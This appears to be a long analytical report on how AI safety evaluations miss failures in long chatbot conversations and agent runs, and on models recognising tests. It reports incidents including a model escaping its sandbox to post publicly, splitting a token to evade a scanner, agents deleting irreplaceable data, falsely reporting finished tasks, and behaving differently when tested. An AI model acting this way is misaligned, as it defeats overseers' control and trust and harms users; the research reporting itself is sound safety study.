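A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and introduce parental controls. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 is more than 95 percent reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, which, even if accurate, allows up to one failure in twenty.

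OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to take account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. The company also introduced safety summaries, short notes about serious risks that ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the share of safe responses rose by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent where a user might harm someone else. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how safe ChatGPT became. A 50 percent improvement could take the safe share from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. OpenAI also designed the test conversations and ran the evaluation itself.

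### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Independent researchers have examined real conversations, though only from people who report that a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and all 19 users' logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels agreed with the majority of human raters in 78 percent of cases.

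After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. One explanation is that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. Another is that people who are becoming attached to a chatbot keep talking to it. Researchers can't use the logs to distinguish between these explanations.

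Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. For violent thoughts, the paper gives the share of encouraging responses as 33.3 percent in one place and 17 percent in another, so neither figure is reliable. The participants volunteered because they felt harmed, so the percentages don't measure how often such failures happen to users in general, but the logs show that the failures do happen outside the laboratory.

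Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested newer models on logs from 18 users. They took stretches of up to 20 messages, gave a model the text up to and including one of the user's messages, and scored its reply. Later inputs always came from the original log, so the model's new replies never changed the course of the conversation.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. In the 20-message version, GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm, so a test that counted only dangerous instructions would have missed its failures to discourage it.

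Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of length, because the final messages stay the same while the history grows. The comparison isn't exact, because only conversations with enough earlier messages could supply the longer versions, and the added text contained more of the original chatbot's bad replies. After adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, the researchers still found that 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points and lowered how often the chatbots discouraged harm by about 4 points. They found no clear effect on flattery or on active help with harm.

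In these conversations, setting GPT-5.4 to high reasoning reduced delusional content by only 2.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The large benefit Cisco found from reasoning in Grok may therefore not extend to this kind of failure, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models.

Replaying old logs can exaggerate the danger, because a newer model might never have let the conversation reach that point. Replaying can also understate the danger. GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50.3 percent of its replies in the replay, compared with 86.2 percent in the original logs. Part of that drop was expected because the researchers deliberately selected bad stretches, but the replay also lacked features of the real product, such as its standing instructions and its memory of earlier chats.

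Scoring replies one at a time can also miss a user's decline, however long the test is. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply may appear benign while the conversation as a whole shows the user's condition deteriorating.

### Repeated sessions and stored memory

A person can use a chatbot heavily for months without having many long conversations. In the logs from 19 users, the median conversation had only 14 messages, yet some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages in hundreds of conversations. One user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted that message into several new chats.

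A memory feature can do something similar automatically by adding information from earlier chats to the model's input. A test that uses a fresh account for each prompt may therefore not represent even the first message of a regular user's new chat. None of the experiments described above included stored memory. Stored memory could carry a delusion accepted in an earlier chat into a new one, or it could carry a warning, as OpenAI intends its safety summaries to do.

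Studies that follow users for weeks mostly measure effects on the users, not the safety of the replies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference persisted among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended. The effect was larger for people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day.

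The effect is small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. But 84 percent said productivity was their most frequent use, and some described asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. If ChatGPT makes people lonelier by replacing such exchanges, it can do so even when every reply is safe, so an adversarial test of any length would miss the effect.

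Trials that introduce people to a chatbot can show effects only on new users, so Zhao and colleagues studied people who stopped using AI. They count the four-week randomised trial that MIT and OpenAI researchers published in 2025 among the trials with this limit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion every day or play word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

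By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicted lower well-being among 439 people who completed a follow-up survey. The researchers observed people's existing habits, so unhappier people may have been more likely to keep using a companion.

### What a single-turn pass predicts about turn 50

Single-turn scores give some indication of how models behave in longer conversations. In Cisco's tests, five Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had attack success rates below 5 percent for single prompts and between 11 and 25 percent for multi-turn conversations. Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok had single-prompt rates of 18 percent or more and multi-turn rates above 43 percent.

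A single-turn rate can't be reliably converted into a multi-turn rate. In Cisco's tests, the multi-turn rate was about five times the single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and nine times for GPT-5.4, but about three-quarters lower for Nova 2 Lite. Over four turns in *MultiTurnPSB*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's unsafe rate fell by almost nine-tenths against one attacker and rose at turn 2 against another. An issuer therefore can't calculate a limit for turn 50 by scaling up the hypothetical chatbot's single-turn limit of 0.57 percent.

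Only Salmani and Lewis measured how models respond to a persistent attacker at around turn 50. Llama-3.2-3B's first replies to a medical request and a weapons request were always safe, but only 22 percent of its 51st replies were safe for the medical request and 44 percent for the weapons request. A perfect single-turn score therefore doesn't guarantee safety at turn 50, but the study tested only three small models on two requests, which is too few to establish what is typical.

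A good estimate of how often long conversations harm ordinary users would need a random sample of those conversations, including ones that ended well, and people to score them. Developers hold the logs. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers, which would help identify warning signs. To calculate a harm rate, researchers would also need to know how many conversations of each length had no such problem.

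Evaluators could test whether conversation length itself makes replies less safe, without any user data. They could place the same harmful request at turns 1, 10 and 50 of otherwise innocent conversations, with and without stored memory. If the replies were equally safe at all three points, the declines seen so far would more likely be due to users' persistence than to length. The issuer of a certification would then have some evidence that a single-turn result also applies to longer conversations in which users don't keep pushing.

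## What happens to safety over long agent runs

In a conversation, each reply adds text that influences later replies. An agent's actions also change the files, accounts and services it works with, and those changes persist. If an agent that handles refunds pays the wrong customer at step 12, apologizing later doesn't return the money. If it also writes "refund approved" in the customer's record, it may read that note at step 60 and treat it as fact.

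Two other problems grow with the length of a run. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a run fills the window, the scaffold has to drop or compress earlier steps, and an instruction such as "ask before paying more than $500" may disappear with them. Agents also gain access to more data and tools as they work. Reading customer records and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that has read the records can leak them in the email.

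### The same scenarios with four and ten turns

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that took three turns to do damage. An agent has to prepare a status update for a building permit. According to a summary, the building passed every inspection, but the source records show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. In the first turn, the agent reads the source records. In the second, the user asks it not to redo the whole review, and it writes that it found no discrepancy that would block the permit. In the third, the user mentions the deadline and the agent finalises the permit. A test that ended after the first turn would have recorded only that the agent sensibly checked the records.

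Jia and colleagues ran 1,072 scenarios on 12 models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.4 played the user, adapting its pressure to what the agent had just done, and judged whether each run was safe. A run lasted at most four turns, and in each turn the agent could make one tool call or give a final answer. On average, 47.1 percent of runs were unsafe.

To test whether the four-turn limit hid later failures, the researchers ran 180 scenarios across five models with limits of both four and ten turns. They included extra scenarios for two risks they expected to depend on length. In long-horizon instability, small errors build up over several steps and the agent skips the checks that would catch them. In objective drift, the agent gradually replaces the goal it was given.

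| Kind of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) | 0.035 |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) | 0.031 |
| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) | 1.000 |
| The other 14 kinds | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) | Not given |

The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which uses only the scenarios whose result changed. For long-horizon instability, a p-value of 0.031 means that exactly six scenarios changed, all from safe to unsafe. For all 180 scenarios, the p-value implies that 17 became unsafe and six became safe. In the other categories, 11 became unsafe and six became safe, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.33). The evidence that extra turns cause harm therefore comes mainly from six scenarios in one category.

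Six is a small number given how often people disagree about such runs. Pairs of human raters labelling 160 four-turn runs agreed 80 percent of the time, and individual raters agreed with GPT-5.4 78 percent of the time.

The results also suggest that most of the danger came early. If runs that were still safe had kept failing at a constant rate, the unsafe share would have grown from 43.3 percent after four turns to about 76 percent after ten, but the observed share was 49.4 percent. Part of the gap arose because some runs ended before the limit. But in a separate analysis of 170 unsafe runs, the first unsafe step came within two turns in 93 of them. Salmani and Lewis similarly found that most of the decline in their long conversations came in the first six replies.

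For most of these risks, a four-turn test would have found nearly as many failures as a ten-turn test, but it would have missed about a fifth of the long-horizon instability failures. Both tests are short by the standards of real agents, since ten turns allow at most ten tool calls.

### Does every agent eventually cause a violation?

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) models how risk accumulates through steps that look safe individually. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The first two measures can only go up, so an agent that reads a password counts as exposed to it for the rest of the run.

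They then treat a run as a Markov chain, in which the next level depends only on the current one, and estimate the chance of each move between levels from 285 runs by Claude Sonnet.

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

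"Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning a run can't leave it. Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that a run starting at any level has a 100 percent chance of ending there. They conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it.

They acknowledge that this conclusion follows from the model's design. If a violation is permanent and always possible, it will eventually happen, however unlikely it is at each step. If the chance of a violation is q per step, the chance of n clean steps is (1 − q)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even an agent with a one-in-a-million chance per step is certain to cause a violation eventually, after a million steps on average.

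The time to a violation is more informative than its certainty. Let T be the average number of steps to a violation from each level. A critical run has a 7 percent chance per step, so

T_critical = 1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3

The other levels follow from the table:

T_elevated = (1 + 0.12 × T_critical) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 14.3

T_mild = (1 + 0.13 × T_elevated) ÷ 0.26 ≈ 11.0

T_safe = (1 + 0.32 × T_mild + 0.14 × T_elevated) ÷ 0.46 ≈ 14.2

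The runs in the study lasted 8.3 steps on average, so many of them would have ended before a violation. Of the 357 runs collected, 186 contained one.

The model has no state in which the agent has finished its task and stopped. If an agent has a chance f of finishing at each step and a chance q of causing a violation, the chance that it ever causes one is q ÷ (q + f). With f at 10 percent and q at 0.1 percent, that is about 1 percent. An agent with no network tools could also run forever without a violation, because under the study's rules a violation requires a network action.

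An average of 14 steps also hides large differences between types of task.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% |

Part of this difference comes from how the study defines a violation. The rules check whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that removed every private detail before sending a summary would still count as having leaked data. Communication tasks usually require an agent to read something and then send something, so a rate of 100 percent is less alarming than it sounds.

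Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that warns when a violation is likely. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent and wrongly flagged 38.2 percent. But the monitor is given the type of task, and using that information alone gives similar results. Flagging every communication and data-handling run before it started would have caught 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97 percent) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones (12 percent). Passing a safety certification on debugging tasks is therefore very weak evidence that an agent will be safe when it sends emails.

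### Harm in runs that count as successes

Both of these studies used scenarios designed to elicit unsafe behaviour from agents. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for harm in ordinary work, using 2,518 runs on standard benchmarks of programming, computer use and biological data analysis. The programming and computer-use runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest runs reached 200.

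Researchers found 65 unsafe actions, most of which destroyed files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, 75 percent were irreversible, and in 97 percent of cases the agent didn't acknowledge any risk. Many came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed other resources to continue. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

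The 65 harmful actions occurred in at most 2.6 percent of the 2,518 runs. That count is uncertain because the two language models that reviewed the runs disagreed more about safety than about anything else. The audit also started from a keyword search, so it may have missed harmful actions that contained none of the keywords.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how ordinary mistakes spread. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in programming and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4 and 58.1 percent of the time. Some of that jump may reflect hard tasks, since an agent given a task beyond its ability will make many mistakes in a row even if none causes the next. But the researchers also had a language model trace mistakes to their origins. New mistakes made up 58 percent of the total in the first third of a run and 39 percent in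 the last third, and the rest followed from earlier ones.

Longer runs would be riskier even if mistakes didn't spread. An agent with a constant 3 percent chance of a mistake at each step has a 26 percent chance of making at least one mistake over ten steps and a 95 percent chance over a hundred. Most of these mistakes only affect the task, but an agent that has lost track of which files matter is more likely to delete the wrong ones.

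### Reading the logs

An evaluator who looks only at the end of a run will miss many failures. The last step looked correct in 84.1 percent of the failed programming and computer-use runs. Even a search of the whole log for suspicious text patterns missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions.

Kirgis and colleagues show that reading logs can change how an agent is assessed. They studied a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Half of its 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the original scores had understated the agents' capability.

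A safety problem was also visible in the logs but not in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly, but customers who pushed for an exception were about four times as likely to get an improper refund, credit or upgrade from GPT-4 Turbo as from Gemini. This comparison used only 13 tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference would still matter to a company choosing an agent to handle refunds.

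Reading every log by hand is impractical, and language models can't yet do it reliably. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The best located it in 26.8 percent of programming runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task did better. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can check a run for one specific behaviour far more easily than it can carry out the run's task. That may well be true of a deleted database, but the faulty assumption that led to the deletion is much harder to recognise. For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues recommend searching broadly and having people confirm the hits.

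### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether agents finish long tasks as reliably as short ones. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, ranging from ones a person could finish within five minutes to ones needing two hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

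Each run received a score between 0 and 1 for the subtasks it completed, weighted by importance. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent, perhaps because an agent can process a large stack of documents in a few steps.

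The title refers to pass@1, the chance that an agent succeeds on a single attempt. Khanal and colleagues also use pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all of k attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, pass^k would equal p^k. The paper cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at retail customer-service tasks. Eight independent attempts at that rate would all succeed 2 percent of the time, but the measured figure was 25 percent. The agent evidently succeeds almost every time on some tasks and often fails on others, so its average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on any particular task.

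They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently and begins, for example, to repeat itself or contradict what it found earlier. Their detector looks at the last five tool calls and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p_i × log p_i

where p_i is the share of calls that went to tool i. A high value means that the agent is switching among many tools, and a sudden rise to a high value counts as a meltdown. The strongest models had the most meltdowns, in up to 19 percent of runs, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to their more ambitious plans. Adding a memory to the scaffold didn't improve scores on long tasks for any of the ten models.

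These results measure whether agents finish their work rather than whether they are safe, and an agent that gives up halfway may have done no harm. But they show that agents can rank differently on longer tasks, so a buyer can't assume the most reliable agent on five-minute tasks will also be the most reliable on two-hour ones.

### Six agents for two weeks

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents for much longer in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to group chats. Twenty researchers then used the agents and tried to break them over two weeks. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents kept memory files between sessions and could edit their own operating instructions.

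Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and got stuck in loops that wasted computing resources. In several cases they reported finishing a task when they hadn't. One agent, asked to protect a secret, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

Shapira and colleagues present 11 case studies that they chose as representative, which Dhodapkar and Pishori inaccurately describe as 11 categories of failure. Shapira and colleagues also report unsuccessful attempts to make agents misbehave, including one in which an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. Their study shows that the failures in the case studies can happen, but not how often they do.

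Shapira and colleagues observed unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another, which a short test with one user and a fresh agent couldn't have shown. But many of the failures didn't need two weeks to develop. For example, an evaluator could find out in minutes whether an agent takes orders from a stranger. The two weeks may have helped mainly by giving twenty people time to try many different things.

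People also started most of the agents' actions during the two weeks. The software was supposed to prompt each agent every 30 minutes and run scheduled jobs, but both features were unreliable. Agents usually asked for instructions when they could have continued alone. The study is therefore better evidence about supervised use than about agents left to work alone for two weeks.

*Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulation for observing AI agents more continuously. Many agents share one world and receive live data from outside it. Experimenters can stage a phishing attack or a sudden shortage of resources, then watch whether the damage spreads and how the population recovers. Testing one agent at a time can show whether that agent resists an attack, but not how its failure would affect the others.

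### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work independently for very long periods, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

One failure happened while the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, was meant to block outside access, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and posted the result publicly.

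Earlier models had given up at this point, so they stayed inside because they were less persistent, not because the sandbox was secure. Since the new model took an hour to get out, an evaluator who stopped after 50 minutes would have recorded that it stayed inside. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation software. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole string never reached the scanner. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A safeguard that checks one action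 at a time can miss such a plan because each step may look acceptable.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. A new monitor evaluates the run as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity.

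At least one of those judgements is debatable. The model had issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no damage only because it timed out before running.

OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That record is short and depends on the company noticing any failures. OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't specify how many runs it replayed. The account is strong evidence that good pre-release tests can miss failures in long runs, but much weaker evidence that the new safeguards solved the problem.

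### Why test suites run short of long tasks

OpenAI concludes that tests should match the length of real runs, but long test tasks are scarce and expensive. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Khanal and colleagues note that METR found this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to eight in about 21 months.

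Evaluators need tasks on both sides of that halfway point to estimate it. Once a model completes nearly all the longest tasks in a suite, they learn only that its limit is beyond the lengths tested. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work, because the most direct way to find out how long a task takes people is to have people do it. Ten 40-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 1,200 hours. Khanal and colleagues estimated task times and checked a sample against their own completion times. A quarter of their tasks are in the longest group, which covers everything from two hours up, so that group's results can't show whether an agent that can handle three-hour tasks could also handle three-day tasks.

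Evaluators can't replace one long run with many short tasks. Forty one-hour tasks add up to 40 hours of exposure, but the agent starts each one with clean files and an empty context, so nothing that goes wrong in the first hour can cause harm in the fortieth. A continuous 40-hour safety test would also need an environment that stays realistic throughout, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real workplaces. Real work provides both the length and the realism, which is why OpenAI's most useful new tests came from incidents in its own use of the model. Evaluators who certify a model before release can't draw on evidence from its real-world use.

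## Systems that behave differently when tested

An agent that notices flaws in a simulated workplace may work out that it is being tested. It may not mention this in its reasoning, and even if it does, it may not act any differently. The certificate is misleading only if the agent behaves differently because it believes it is being tested.

Suppose that a chatbot fails in 2 percent of real conversations. It recognises 90 percent of test conversations and never fails in those. In the other 10 percent it fails as often as in real use, so the measured failure rate is

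0.10 × 2% = 0.2%

With 10,000 test conversations, the 95 percent interval around that figure would run from about 0.12 to 0.31 percent, and with a million, from 0.19 to 0.21 percent. The extra conversations would make the estimate of the failure rate in testing more precise, but they wouldn't show the rate in real use. A test of 520 conversations would find no failures 35 percent of the time, although a chatbot that failed in 2 percent of them would have less than one chance in 30,000 of passing.

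More generally, if the test conversations otherwise resemble real ones,

measured rate − real rate = (r − f) × (h_aware − h_unaware)

Here r is the share of tests the system classifies as tests, and f is the share of real conversations it misclassifies as tests. The other two terms are its failure rates when it does and doesn't classify a conversation as a test. If those rates are equal, the measured failure rate matches the rate in real use, even if the system recognises every test. If the system fails more often when it classifies a conversation as a test, the test overstates its failure rate in real use. The formula doesn't depend on whether the system mentions the test in its reasoning.

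### Can models tell tests from real use?

Research on whether AI models can tell they are being tested began with an anecdote from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked mid-task that someone might have planted an odd sentence to check whether it was paying attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement. Needham's team showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent runs.

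Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The test transcripts were also more often short questions and answers, while the real ones included more coding sessions, so the models may have partly recognised the format.

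Models can internally distinguish tests from real use even when they aren't asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work. They also counted how often the model's own reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) or discussed how someone would grade or oversee it.

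| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulations built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (pursuing hidden goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

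The judges mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations they misjudged, users were informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

### What models write about being tested

GPT-5.2 identified every reward-hacking test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2 percent of them. It may have recognised the rest without saying so in its reasoning, or it may not have considered whether they were tests until asked, so a low count of mentions doesn't show that a model failed to notice.

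AI systems' mentions of being tested have become much more common. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published work on this with OpenAI in September 2025, and Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn covers it in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. During an experimental run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, mentions rose from 2 percent at an early stage to 20.6 percent at a late one. Some training intended to improve alignment also at least doubled them.

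A year later, Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1 percent of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. Because it had only three days for the work and because of how often Astra mentioned tests, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, so a safety certificate based on the same results would have gone beyond Apollo's own conclusion.

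The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier Claude models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also become less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

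In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are labels in computer code, more often in tests than in real use. The researchers regenerated one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and a smaller model did so by 65.3 points. These models are positive controls, because the researchers trained them to behave differently in tests. The results show that removing mentions of a test can leave the behaviour in place, but not that ordinary models act this way.

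### When awareness changes behaviour

The effect of test awareness is hard to isolate. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that anti-scheming training had cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent, but warned that increased awareness of being tested might have confounded the result. For awareness to explain the whole drop, the trained model would have had to recognise at least 97 percent of the tests and never act covertly in those, because it would still have acted covertly in 13 percent of the rest. A smaller increase in awareness could explain part of the drop.

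According to Bharadwaj's summary, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two versions of the open model OLMo that differ only in some additional training. The newer version mentioned tests more often, and the researchers concluded that this inflated its measured safety.

To find out whether awareness of being tested causes safer behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and nothing else. One method is steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, named after people's tendency to act differently when they know researchers are studying them, describes an early attempt. According to its abstract, awareness can make behaviour safer or less safe, since some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem unlikely.

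Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as finding "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful developer instructions, and limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic suggested that the model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users.

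In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, whose activity changed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. They then held those neurons at their usual level. Doing this to 5,000 neurons reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test from between 12.6 and 51.8 percent, depending on the model and test set, to at most 1.4 percent.

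One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused harmful requests less often. To check whether this was because the model no longer mentioned being tested, Feng and colleagues looked at questions for which it never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons steady still lowered refusals from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding 30,000 randomly chosen neurons steady lowered them only to 54.5 percent.

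Removing the mentions of testing explained 4 to 10 percent of the overall drop in refusals, an effect that could be zero. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, regardless of any awareness of being tested. Unstated awareness could account for at most 39 to 47 percent. When the researchers held only 1,000 neurons steady, mentions of testing fell considerably but refusals barely changed. A steering experiment that suppresses awareness and finds more harmful replies may therefore have partly suppressed refusal directly, so its results can exaggerate the effect of awareness.

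### Guessing what the test is for

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how six models behaved on a test called Respecting Warnings with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The test checks whether a model tries to get round a barrier, such as an access-denied error.

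All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. Success seemed to depend mainly on what a model thought the test measured. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought they should resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for such an instruction.

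Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The result also makes it harder to compare models. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. If Astra guesses the purpose of the test more often, some of that improvement may not appear in real use.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in how Qwen3-32B responds to harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than safety. A single figure for "evaluation awareness" would combine two beliefs that are associated with opposite behaviour.

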